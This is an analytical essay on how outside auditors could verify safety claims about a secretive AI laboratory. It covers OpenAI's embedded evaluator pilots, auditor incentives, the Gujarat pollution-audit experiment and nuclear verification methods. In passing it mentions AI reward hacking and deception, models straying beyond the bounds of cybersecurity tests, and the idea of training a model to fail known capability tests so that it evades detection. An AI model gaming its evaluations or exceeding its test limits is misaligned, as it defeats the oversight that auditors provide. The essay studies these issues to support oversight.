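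Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Members of Transluce's team will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task). OpenAI will provide selected models, test results, safety case documents and access to researchers who can give context. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that would cover every model at a laboratory that releases nothing.

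METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample saved versions of the model and read training records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have agreed only in outline on a second assessment, which concerns monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

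Goodfire may get the deepest view of the models, since it will analyse their internals during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This work seems valuable, but it resembles consulting more than auditing, as thezvi also noticed, so outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

### Three dismissals and a disputed promise

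Critics say that these terms give assessors far less access than employees have. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

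The most serious criticism comes from thezvi, who found that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had given this kind of check as the purpose of embedding evaluators. OpenAI's own September list of tasks for assessors also included checking whether staff had met the conditions of a safety case.

The three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed that autumn saw the agreements as a retreat. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Tomek Korbak, who had been the outside investigators' technical contact, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

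OpenAI and the former employees still disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's policies on sensitive information forbid things that an embedded assessment needs. Balesni and Korbak are not neutral witnesses, since they are in a dispute with the company, but they were well placed to see how it dealt with auditors, and readers can check their criticism of the agreements against the published terms. Whatever OpenAI's motive, an approved list of interviewees will not make its remaining staff more willing to talk.

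OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The planned follow-up with Transluce gives some support to the idea that this is a first step. But Altman promised employee-like access itself, and by the published terms OpenAI has not provided it. The agreements are best read as four useful, fairly narrow investigations, and clean results from all of them would leave claim B largely open.

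### What auditors might leak

OpenAI has reasonable grounds for caution. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of letting evaluators in, including theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists after the work has ended. Their study drew on 39 experts and had support from Google, which has an interest in the findings. They observe that developers restrict access because nobody has mapped or standardized these risks well, and that these restrictions leave evaluators without the information they need. An auditor's security therefore affects how much its verdict is worth.

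Even modest access can reveal a lot about a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Tests can also go wrong when outsiders run them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found model activity that went beyond the intended boundaries of their cybersecurity tests. Some cybersecurity tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards, so an auditor's mistake could cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent.

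METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which developer it came from, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them not to say that it lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have. It also warns them not to bet on prediction markets where they may have inside information.

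METR described these measures in February 2026. The agent hijacking and the database tool exposure happened within about three months after that, so a developer could fairly conclude that even a careful auditor will have lapses.

Embedding reduces this kind of risk, because the files stay with the developer. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the company's staff accompanied the two researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. But embedded assessors overhear and remember more than remote ones do, and restricting their devices doesn't prevent that. According to CNA, AI companies worry that assessors will carry proprietary information to rivals. Assessors could do this unintentionally. METR works with several competing developers, and someone who has seen one company solve a problem may find it hard to ask another company's engineers about the same problem without giving something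 away.

This matters more to the secret laboratory than to OpenAI. A large developer's advantage is spread across data, computers and thousands of staff, but a small laboratory may depend on a single idea that a visitor could easily explain to a rival. The laboratory could divide the work so that the people who test its model never learn how it was trained, but someone would still have to examine the training to establish that the tested model is the best one. The laboratory might reasonably bar those few people from working for a competitor during a cooling-off period, which OpenAI's protocols include. If the period also barred them from auditing competitors, they would lose much of their livelihood, and the laboratory they had just audited would be the obvious party to compensate them.

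## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the laboratory for income has a reason to please it. The same conflict exists in most auditing, because the audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Secrecy makes the conflict worse, because outsiders cannot redo the work and have to consider instead what the auditor stood to gain or lose from its verdict.

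Reputation, the usual answer to this problem, can discipline an auditor only if its mistakes come to light. A secret laboratory has no customers to discover them, so a false opinion about its model might go unnoticed until an accident. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law review article, observes that legal scholars often assert that certifiers protect their reputations, but have paid little attention to how certification markets operate outside credit rating.

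### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Even an honest auditor may profit from telling the public less than it knows. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that learn a seller's private information and choose what to disclose. In some cases, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still capture much of the value at stake.

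Suppose laboratories' safety levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outsiders give each laboratory a reward equal to the safety level they expect of it. If the certifier publishes exact levels for a fee *F*, laboratories with levels above 2*F* will buy, as in the earlier disclosure example, so the certifier earns *F*(1 − 2*F*) per laboratory in the industry. It earns the most, 0.125 per laboratory, by charging 0.25.

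Now suppose the certifier confirms only that a laboratory meets a minimal standard that all laboratories meet. If outsiders assume the worst about any laboratory without a certificate, they will value a certified one at the average, 0.5, and an uncertified one at 0. Every laboratory will therefore pay almost 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier earns nearly four times as much, and outsiders learn nothing about which laboratories are safer.

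The example depends on that suspicion, because no one would buy the certificate if outsiders assumed an uncertified laboratory was average. The result also requires a single certifier that keeps to its announced rule, and laboratories whose safety is already fixed. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that his single-certifier result still holds when bribery is possible, since nobody would bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, but changes when producers choose their own quality, as laboratories do. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that in that case a certifier gives sellers a reason to improve, but quality is still lower than it would be with full information.

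Certificates that reveal little are common and often harmless. *Coarse Grades* notes that the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an American appliance has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. Certifiers that award pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A secretive laboratory would want such a certificate to protect its methods, and a profit-seeking auditor could want it too, for reasons unrelated to trade secrets.

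### Shopping for an opinion

Competition among auditors might solve this problem, but it creates another if the laboratory chooses the auditor. The laboratory can hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation, or try several and publish only the opinion it likes. Suppose each auditor passes 5 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent. A laboratory that secretly approaches five auditors then has about a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one pass for a false claim. An NDA makes such secrecy easy if it hides failed attempts or allows an audit to end without public notice.

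*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes two 2011 studies that found signs of bias in credit ratings paid for by the party being judged. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

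In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required clients to pay them upfront. An agency paid in advance keeps its fee even if its rating disappoints the client, but the client may still hire a different agency next time.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that this can be fixed comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit, with three visits to measure emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, which was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were evidently not taking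 them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
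- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the limit, where a reading would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

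Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some of the same audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, apparently because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above them. In the year before the study, it had punished about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their utilities.

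Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new scheme was offered it at the same time, so there was no randomized comparison. The researchers argue that the reforms depended on one another. A plant could offset higher pay with a bribe unless someone checked the readings, and checks would do little if auditors could still expect plants to rehire them for being lenient.

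### Copying it with few auditors

In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it needed. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Perhaps only two or three of them could judge a particular claim. A lottery among three candidates is not very random, but it still provides most of the benefit, because the laboratory doesn't choose its auditor.

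Central payment is the easiest feature to copy because it requires no extra auditors. Back-checks need a second competent team, though that team can repeat just a sample of the work. Back-checking claim A, that the best model lacks a dangerous capability, is easier than back-checking a factory's emissions, which change from day to day. A laboratory can save an exact copy of the model the first auditor tested, along with its tools and settings, and a second team can run the same tests on it. An organisation cannot be saved this way, so for claim B, that internal controls work, the second team would have to rely on logs or visit again.

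Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to adapt to AI. Another laboratory can check a pollution reading by measuring it again, but two good auditors of an AI system may reasonably disagree about what a set of tests implies. If a second team's opinion determined the first team's pay, auditors would learn to predict each other and write the conventional answer. An AI scheme could safely reward auditors for reproducible test results, but not for agreement about the overall risk.

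Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest audits. A voluntary AI scheme that copied everything except this power might produce accurate reports that the laboratory ignores.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

As in Gujarat's old system, AI developers usually choose who examines them, but payment varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and that some decline. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results. But the contract excerpts published with this policy require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

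METR refuses payment for risk assessments but accepts access and tokens (free use of the models) from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. NPR reports that METR otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test. It discloses whether they did and accepts no funding that depends on the results.

Commercial firms entering the market can have other business with the developers they evaluate. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which already promoted Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen as a warning from accountancy.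 The firm was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company, and it ignored signs of fraud.

The main independence standards come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a checklist of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them. The evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture would probably fail the condition on other commercial business.

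These conditions would still allow a developer to choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee and decide whether to hire it again. They rule out payment for a particular verdict, but an evaluator could get more work from a reputation for leniency.

Personal and financial ties are also hard to police. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum's members for their links to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI. One example is the head of Guidelight, formerly OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in AEF-1: the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

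The forum could close most of these gaps with better disclosure and a waiting period before evaluators join companies they have examined, but it could not reasonably exclude everyone who has worked in the industry. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. Donations help evaluators avoid company fees but do not guarantee independence. AVERI, which does not conduct audits itself, has accepted donations from employees of frontier AI companies and from an AI insurer, according to Fortune.

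### Access as a form of payment

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address developers' use of future access as leverage. An evaluator that takes no money still needs a model to study, and the developer can decline to provide the next one. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

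METR's list of risk assessments shows how much METR depends on companies for access. Of the 22 entries up to late September 2026, METR marks 19 as partnerships with companies. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that METR could download without asking anyone. An auditor can't download a secret laboratory's models, so if it offends the laboratory, it can no longer assess them.

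Developers can also pressure evaluators by limiting their time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its test and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Refusing fees is still worthwhile because it removes the most direct reason to please a client, and an evaluator with other funding can reject bad terms without losing income. METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic and has kept getting access. But METR has also acknowledged leaving unflattering claims out of a public report, partly to protect its relationships. An unpaid auditor like this is more independent than one that needs the fee, but less independent than one whose access the developer cannot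 withdraw. METR recognized the problem early. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* quotes a passage from METR's website that called for outside evaluators to have "formal arrangements and access commitments".

A secret laboratory could commit to keeping its auditor by signing a contract for several years of audits before the first one begins. The auditor could then publish a bad result in the first year without losing the second year's work. This would probably protect the auditor's independence more than working for free would.

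### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

A pooled fund would separate the auditor's income from the laboratory's approval. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate that a leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. The same rate applied to all of SSI's reported $5 billion investment from Nvidia would raise $2.5 million, enough for an AAL-2 audit at Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate. The companies would still need to stay out of the fund's decisions, because if they controlled it, they could collectively favour lenient auditors.

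Having a third party assign the auditor directly addresses opinion shopping, and a pool would do much less without it. A small laboratory could fairly object if the assigned auditor also worked closely with its main rival. It could be allowed to reject one candidate, provided the rejection was made public, but unlimited rejections would in effect let it choose its own auditor again.

Rotating auditors looks like a weaker remedy. The old Gujarat rules limited auditors to three years with the same plant, but false reporting was still common because a lenient auditor could expect work from other plants. Koivula and Tlaie favour rotation as a protection against long-term dependence, and it may also reduce the influence of friendships that form over years. But each new team has to learn the laboratory's systems from the beginning, and the departing team leaves knowing the laboratory's secrets.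 With only a few competent teams, a secret laboratory could soon have shown its methods to all of them.

Auditors could also be held liable for false opinions. If only one false opinion in ten is detected, the penalty has to exceed ten times the auditor's gain from giving one to deter it. A small nonprofit could not pay a penalty as large as the damage from an AI disaster, and one that feared bankruptcy would word its opinions so narrowly that they meant little. Liability suits large commercial firms better, provided it covers dishonesty and carelessness rather than every honest mistake.

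Having a second team repeat the audit under the same secrecy makes a false opinion much more likely to be detected. If these re-audits cover a random fifth of audits and catch every false opinion among them, the penalty needs to exceed only 5, and losing future work might be enough. The AI Evaluator Forum already wants developers to embed several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. The teams have to be independent of each other as well as of the laboratory, which is difficult in such a small field. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member used to be a founding adviser at Transluce. A second team also adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first.

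A re-audit exposes the laboratory's secrets to more people. The laboratory can limit this exposure by having the first auditor lodge its results before anyone knows whether the lottery will select the audit for a re-audit. If it is selected, the second team can rerun the tests on the saved model and read a random sample of the transcripts without learning how the laboratory trained the model. A body other than the laboratory should publish whether the two teams agreed, because a laboratory that could suppress the second opinion could again choose which opinion the public sees.

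## Information barriers and managed access in arms control

All the audits described so far rely on people who see a laboratory's secrets and promise to keep them. Nuclear arms control could not rely on such promises, because no government will show a rival's inspectors how its warheads work. Since the 1990s, scientists have therefore looked for ways to let an inspector check a secret object without seeing it.

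Earlier treaties mostly avoided the problem because inspectors could check limits on deployed weapons by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes inspections under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. The host opened the front end of a missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their technical characteristics.

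A treaty that covered warheads in storage, or required countries to destroy them, would need a better check. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and brings out 100 sealed containers. If some of them hold dummies, the country keeps the real warheads, so the inspector has to confirm what is inside. Opening the containers would confirm it but also reveal the warhead design. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* calls the quest for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand" for this reason. An inspector may well recognize a fake but may be unable to prove that a warhead is genuine without opening it.

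### Attributes, templates and the information barrier

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) describes two ways to check a closed container. In an attribute check, the two sides agree on a few unclassified properties a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and equipment tests for each one. In a template check, the equipment takes a detailed fingerprint of the object and compares it with the fingerprint of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

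An attribute check is easier to set up because nobody has to produce a real warhead beforehand. But once the threshold is fixed, the host knows how little plutonium it can present and still pass. If the threshold is 2 kilograms and the warhead contains 4 (both figures are invented), the host can put 2 kilograms in the container and keep the rest. A template check would catch this, but someone has to establish that the reference warhead is real, and its fingerprint is also secret.

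With either method, the equipment has to measure something classified. The usual solution is an information barrier, equipment that measures the object, analyses the data automatically and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

One official effort to build such a system was the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and involved the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two countries wanted to place material from their weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified forms. The partners chose an attribute check, which, according to Glaser and colleagues, confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass was above a minimum, and that its mix of isotopes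 fell within certain limits. A container could pass this check without holding a warhead.

The partners in the Trilateral Initiative made substantial progress on how inspections would work at particular sites. Then elections changed the leadership of both countries, and the new administrations, in Shea's words, "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The project ended before inspectors could find out how well its equipment worked in real inspections. It left behind a model verification agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think could still serve as the basis for a real one.

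In June 2009, British and Norwegian specialists rehearsed an inspection at a mock-up of a dismantlement plant in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played a non-nuclear inspecting country. The teams tried out two prototypes of a jointly designed information barrier in the project's first field test of the technology. According to the UK government, the scenario involved two fictitious states and one notional class of warhead, and the partners took several steps to reduce the risk of spreading weapon secrets.

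That risk affects inspectors as well as hosts. In a working paper for the same conference, the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) held that inspectors have their own duty not to gain information that could help someone build a weapon. An AI auditor may likewise prefer not to receive a model's working attack on a computer network, since an auditor who never receives the attack cannot leak it.

### Certification and authentication

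An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. Before agreeing to the equipment's use, the host has to make sure that it reveals nothing classified, which Glaser and colleagues call certification. The inspector has to make sure that the particular device being used works as designed and that its readings are genuine, which is called authentication.

The two aims conflict because authenticating the device could expose what the host needs to protect. The inspector would want to see the raw data behind the green light and take the device apart after the inspection. But the raw data are secret, and a device that has measured a real warhead may still hold traces of them in memory. The host would prefer to keep the device on its own premises, where it would have months to install a hidden switch that turns the light green. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired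 by game of marbles* describes how an inspector could siphon off sensitive data and how an owner could make harmless objects look like warheads. Each side therefore has reason to distrust a device that the other has had to itself, even overnight.

Another difficulty was that inspectors could calibrate and authenticate the Trilateral Initiative's equipment only with unclassified material, which might be quite unlike the classified material it was meant to measure. An inspector who saw the equipment give correct results for test samples still would not know how it would respond to a weapon component.

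Choosing equipment at random gives the inspector some protection against rigged devices. The host can supply ten identical devices, from which the inspector picks one to use and several to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector is very likely to find out. If it has rigged only one, the inspector has a nine in ten chance of using a different one. But random choice does not reveal a flaw that both sides overlooked or stop the host from tampering with the chosen device afterwards.

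Good equipment may not be enough to make verification credible. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain ran a dismantlement exercise in which participants played hosts and inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily people's confidence in the process could be disrupted.

### A match that reveals nothing

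Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid recording the secret, which would leave very little for a barrier to hide. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They illustrate it with marbles. Alice has two bags that contain the same number of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob of this without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them to check that they match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the two totals are equal, Bob can be fairly sure that the bags held equal numbers, but he can't work out how many marbles came from the bags because he never counted that pair beforehand. If Alice had rigged one pair, there was only a one in ten chance that Bob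 would leave it uncounted.

For a warhead, the marbles are neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Dense parts stop more of them, so together the counts form an image of the inside, which the inspector must not see. The three researchers' first version, from 2012, gave the detectors random starting counts. In the version they published in Nature, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the host instead preloads each detector with the complement of the count expected behind a genuine warhead. The complement is whatever must be added to reach an agreed total. With invented counts and an agreed total of 1,000, it works like this:

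| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count through a genuine warhead (secret) | 300 | 700 | 550 |
| Host's preload (secret) | 700 | 300 | 450 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Expected count through a substitute (secret) | 450 | 700 | 550 |
| **Total for the substitute** | **1,150** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead they are all about 1,000, which is what the detectors would record if there were no preload and nothing in the beam. She could have predicted these numbers before the inspection, so she learns nothing about the design. The substitute lacks some dense material in front of the first detector, so 150 extra neutrons get through. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of their size, which is about 32 for a count of 1,000. An excess of 150 is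 nearly five times that and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The random variation in the total could also reveal the secret. If the host could set the first detector to exactly 700, only the count of 300 neutrons that crossed the warhead would vary. The variation in the total would be about 17 instead of 32, and an inspector who saw enough repetitions could infer the 300. The host therefore creates the preload by exposing the detector to neutrons, so that the preload also varies randomly. The variation in the total is then about 32 whatever the warhead's design.

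A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to suit the substitute. With 550 in the first detector, the substitute's total comes to exactly 1,000. To catch this, the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. Suppose there is one reference warhead and one substitute, with a set of detectors made for each. If the inspector swaps the sets, the first detector will show about 850 for the reference and 1,150 for the substitute, which exposes the cheating. The host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in one round and a one in 32 chance over five rounds. Slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. Cheating also risks giving away design information, since totals that don't match reveal something about the objects.

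*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a working version built at Princeton. It used small cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead, with seven detectors behind them. Each detector was a tube of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes had no electronics for the host to tamper with or the inspector to bug. The agreed total was about 1,200 bubbles.

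When the object matched the reference, the totals differed from the agreed figure by no more than chance would explain. Philippe and colleagues then tried four fakes. The test easily exposed the three in which they had reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was weaker for the fourth, in which they had swapped one steel cube for an aluminium one, because a genuine object would produce a discrepancy that large about 1.3 per cent of the time. They suggested repeating the test or using a stricter criterion for differences this small. They tested one orientation at one neutron energy, without any nuclear material, so the experiment shows that the principle works but not that it would catch every clever fake.

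The protocol also shows only that objects are alike, so it depends on finding one reference object that everyone accepts as genuine. If the reference is a dummy, other dummies will match it and pass inspection. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could choose the reference from weapons on active missiles, where a country would be foolish to put a fake.

### Managed access

Inspectors also have to enter buildings, which are harder to put behind an information barrier. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see to protect its secrets but still has to answer their question. The best-known rules are in the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. They apply to challenge inspections, in which one member country asks the OPCW, which enforces the treaty, to inspect a suspicious site in another.

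The host may remove sensitive papers, put shrouds over equipment and log off computers. It may also create an information barrier by restricting the analysis of samples so that inspectors learn only whether banned chemicals or their traces are present. At a site with many sensitive rooms, it may ask inspectors to choose only a certain number to visit.

The inspectors choose which rooms to enter, and their chance of finding evidence depends on how many rooms contain it. Suppose a site has 50 rooms and the inspectors may enter 10, which they pick at random. If the evidence is in a single room, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If it is spread over five rooms, they have about a 69 per cent chance of entering at least one of them. Random selection is therefore much better at detecting a production line that occupies several rooms than a single flask.

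Under the treaty's managed access rules, a host that shrouds a machine or closes a room must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. For example, it might lift part of the shroud or let inspectors look in from the doorway. A company that refuses an auditor's request on grounds of confidentiality usually does not have to offer an alternative.

No country asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so it is hard to say how well these rules work under pressure. There is more experience with nuclear inspections. Baker lists some of the precautions that made them acceptable: hosts escort the inspectors and examine their equipment on arrival, and the inspectors' cameras do not transmit live pictures. He also cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of inspectors leaking confidential information since 1970. The IAEA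 was reporting on itself, but countries that had lost secrets would have had good reason to complain.

### How far the analogy carries for claim A

An information barrier is easy to imagine for claim A, that the secret laboratory's best model lacks a dangerous capability such as hacking. A sealed computer would load the model, give it an agreed series of hacking tasks and show a green light if the model failed them. The inspector would not see the model or its answers.

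A green light would be much weaker evidence for an AI model than for a warhead. A plutonium bomb must contain plutonium, which gives off the same radiation whether or not its owner wants to pass the test. Nobody has found a comparable attribute that shows whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

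The laboratory also wants to show that its model lacks a capability, whereas a country that offers a warhead for dismantling wants to show that something is present. Auditors read the model's written reasoning to judge whether it failed a task because it could not do it, and a barrier that shows only a light would deprive them of that evidence. Like the host that knows the plutonium threshold, a laboratory that knows the tasks in advance could manipulate the result, in its case by training the model to fail them.

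A template check does no better, because there is no model that everyone accepts as safe. Even if regulators approved one, the laboratory's next model would differ from it by design, and the mismatch would not show whether the new model was dangerous. Two sides inspecting warheads can agree on how much manufacturing variation to allow, but nobody knows how large a change to a model's weights is harmless. A template could still help establish whether the laboratory is running the same model that an auditor tested last month, but not whether that model is safe.

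Copying is the biggest problem with inspecting AI models this way. A country that gives up a warhead has one fewer, but a laboratory can submit a model for inspection and keep an identical copy, or a better model, on another machine. It can also give the inspected model new tools soon after the inspectors leave. Choosing rooms at random would not help much, because staff could move a trained model while the inspectors were in the corridor, as they could a flask but not a production line.

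Nuclear inspectors have similarly missed undeclared work. For decades, the IAEA's system concentrated on the facilities that countries declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, with some of the work done in undeclared buildings next to declared sites. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for secret facilities. Baker finds no known major failures under the strongest version of its system, though this does not rule out failures that nobody has noticed. The laboratory's undeclared model is like Iraq's undeclared buildings, but it takes up far less space.

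### Checking narrower facts

The best reply to these objections is that the means of making a model are hard to hide, even if the model itself may be easy to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which fill large buildings and consume a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can count chips and read power meters. They may be unable to verify Claim A as a whole, but they might be able to check a set of narrower facts that the laboratory declares.

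Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two, much as nuclear inspectors now do. Inspectors first check that the declared uses of the chips were as described, including which models came out of them and how those models scored on agreed tests. They then check that there were no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. For this they could use security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure electricity. They could also draw on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Applied to the secret laboratory, the declared facts might be these:

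- The laboratory has 20,000 AI chips at two named sites.
- Its records account for what those chips did over the past year, and the power readings agree.
- The most heavily trained model in those records is the one that the auditor tested.
- That model scored below an agreed level on an agreed test.

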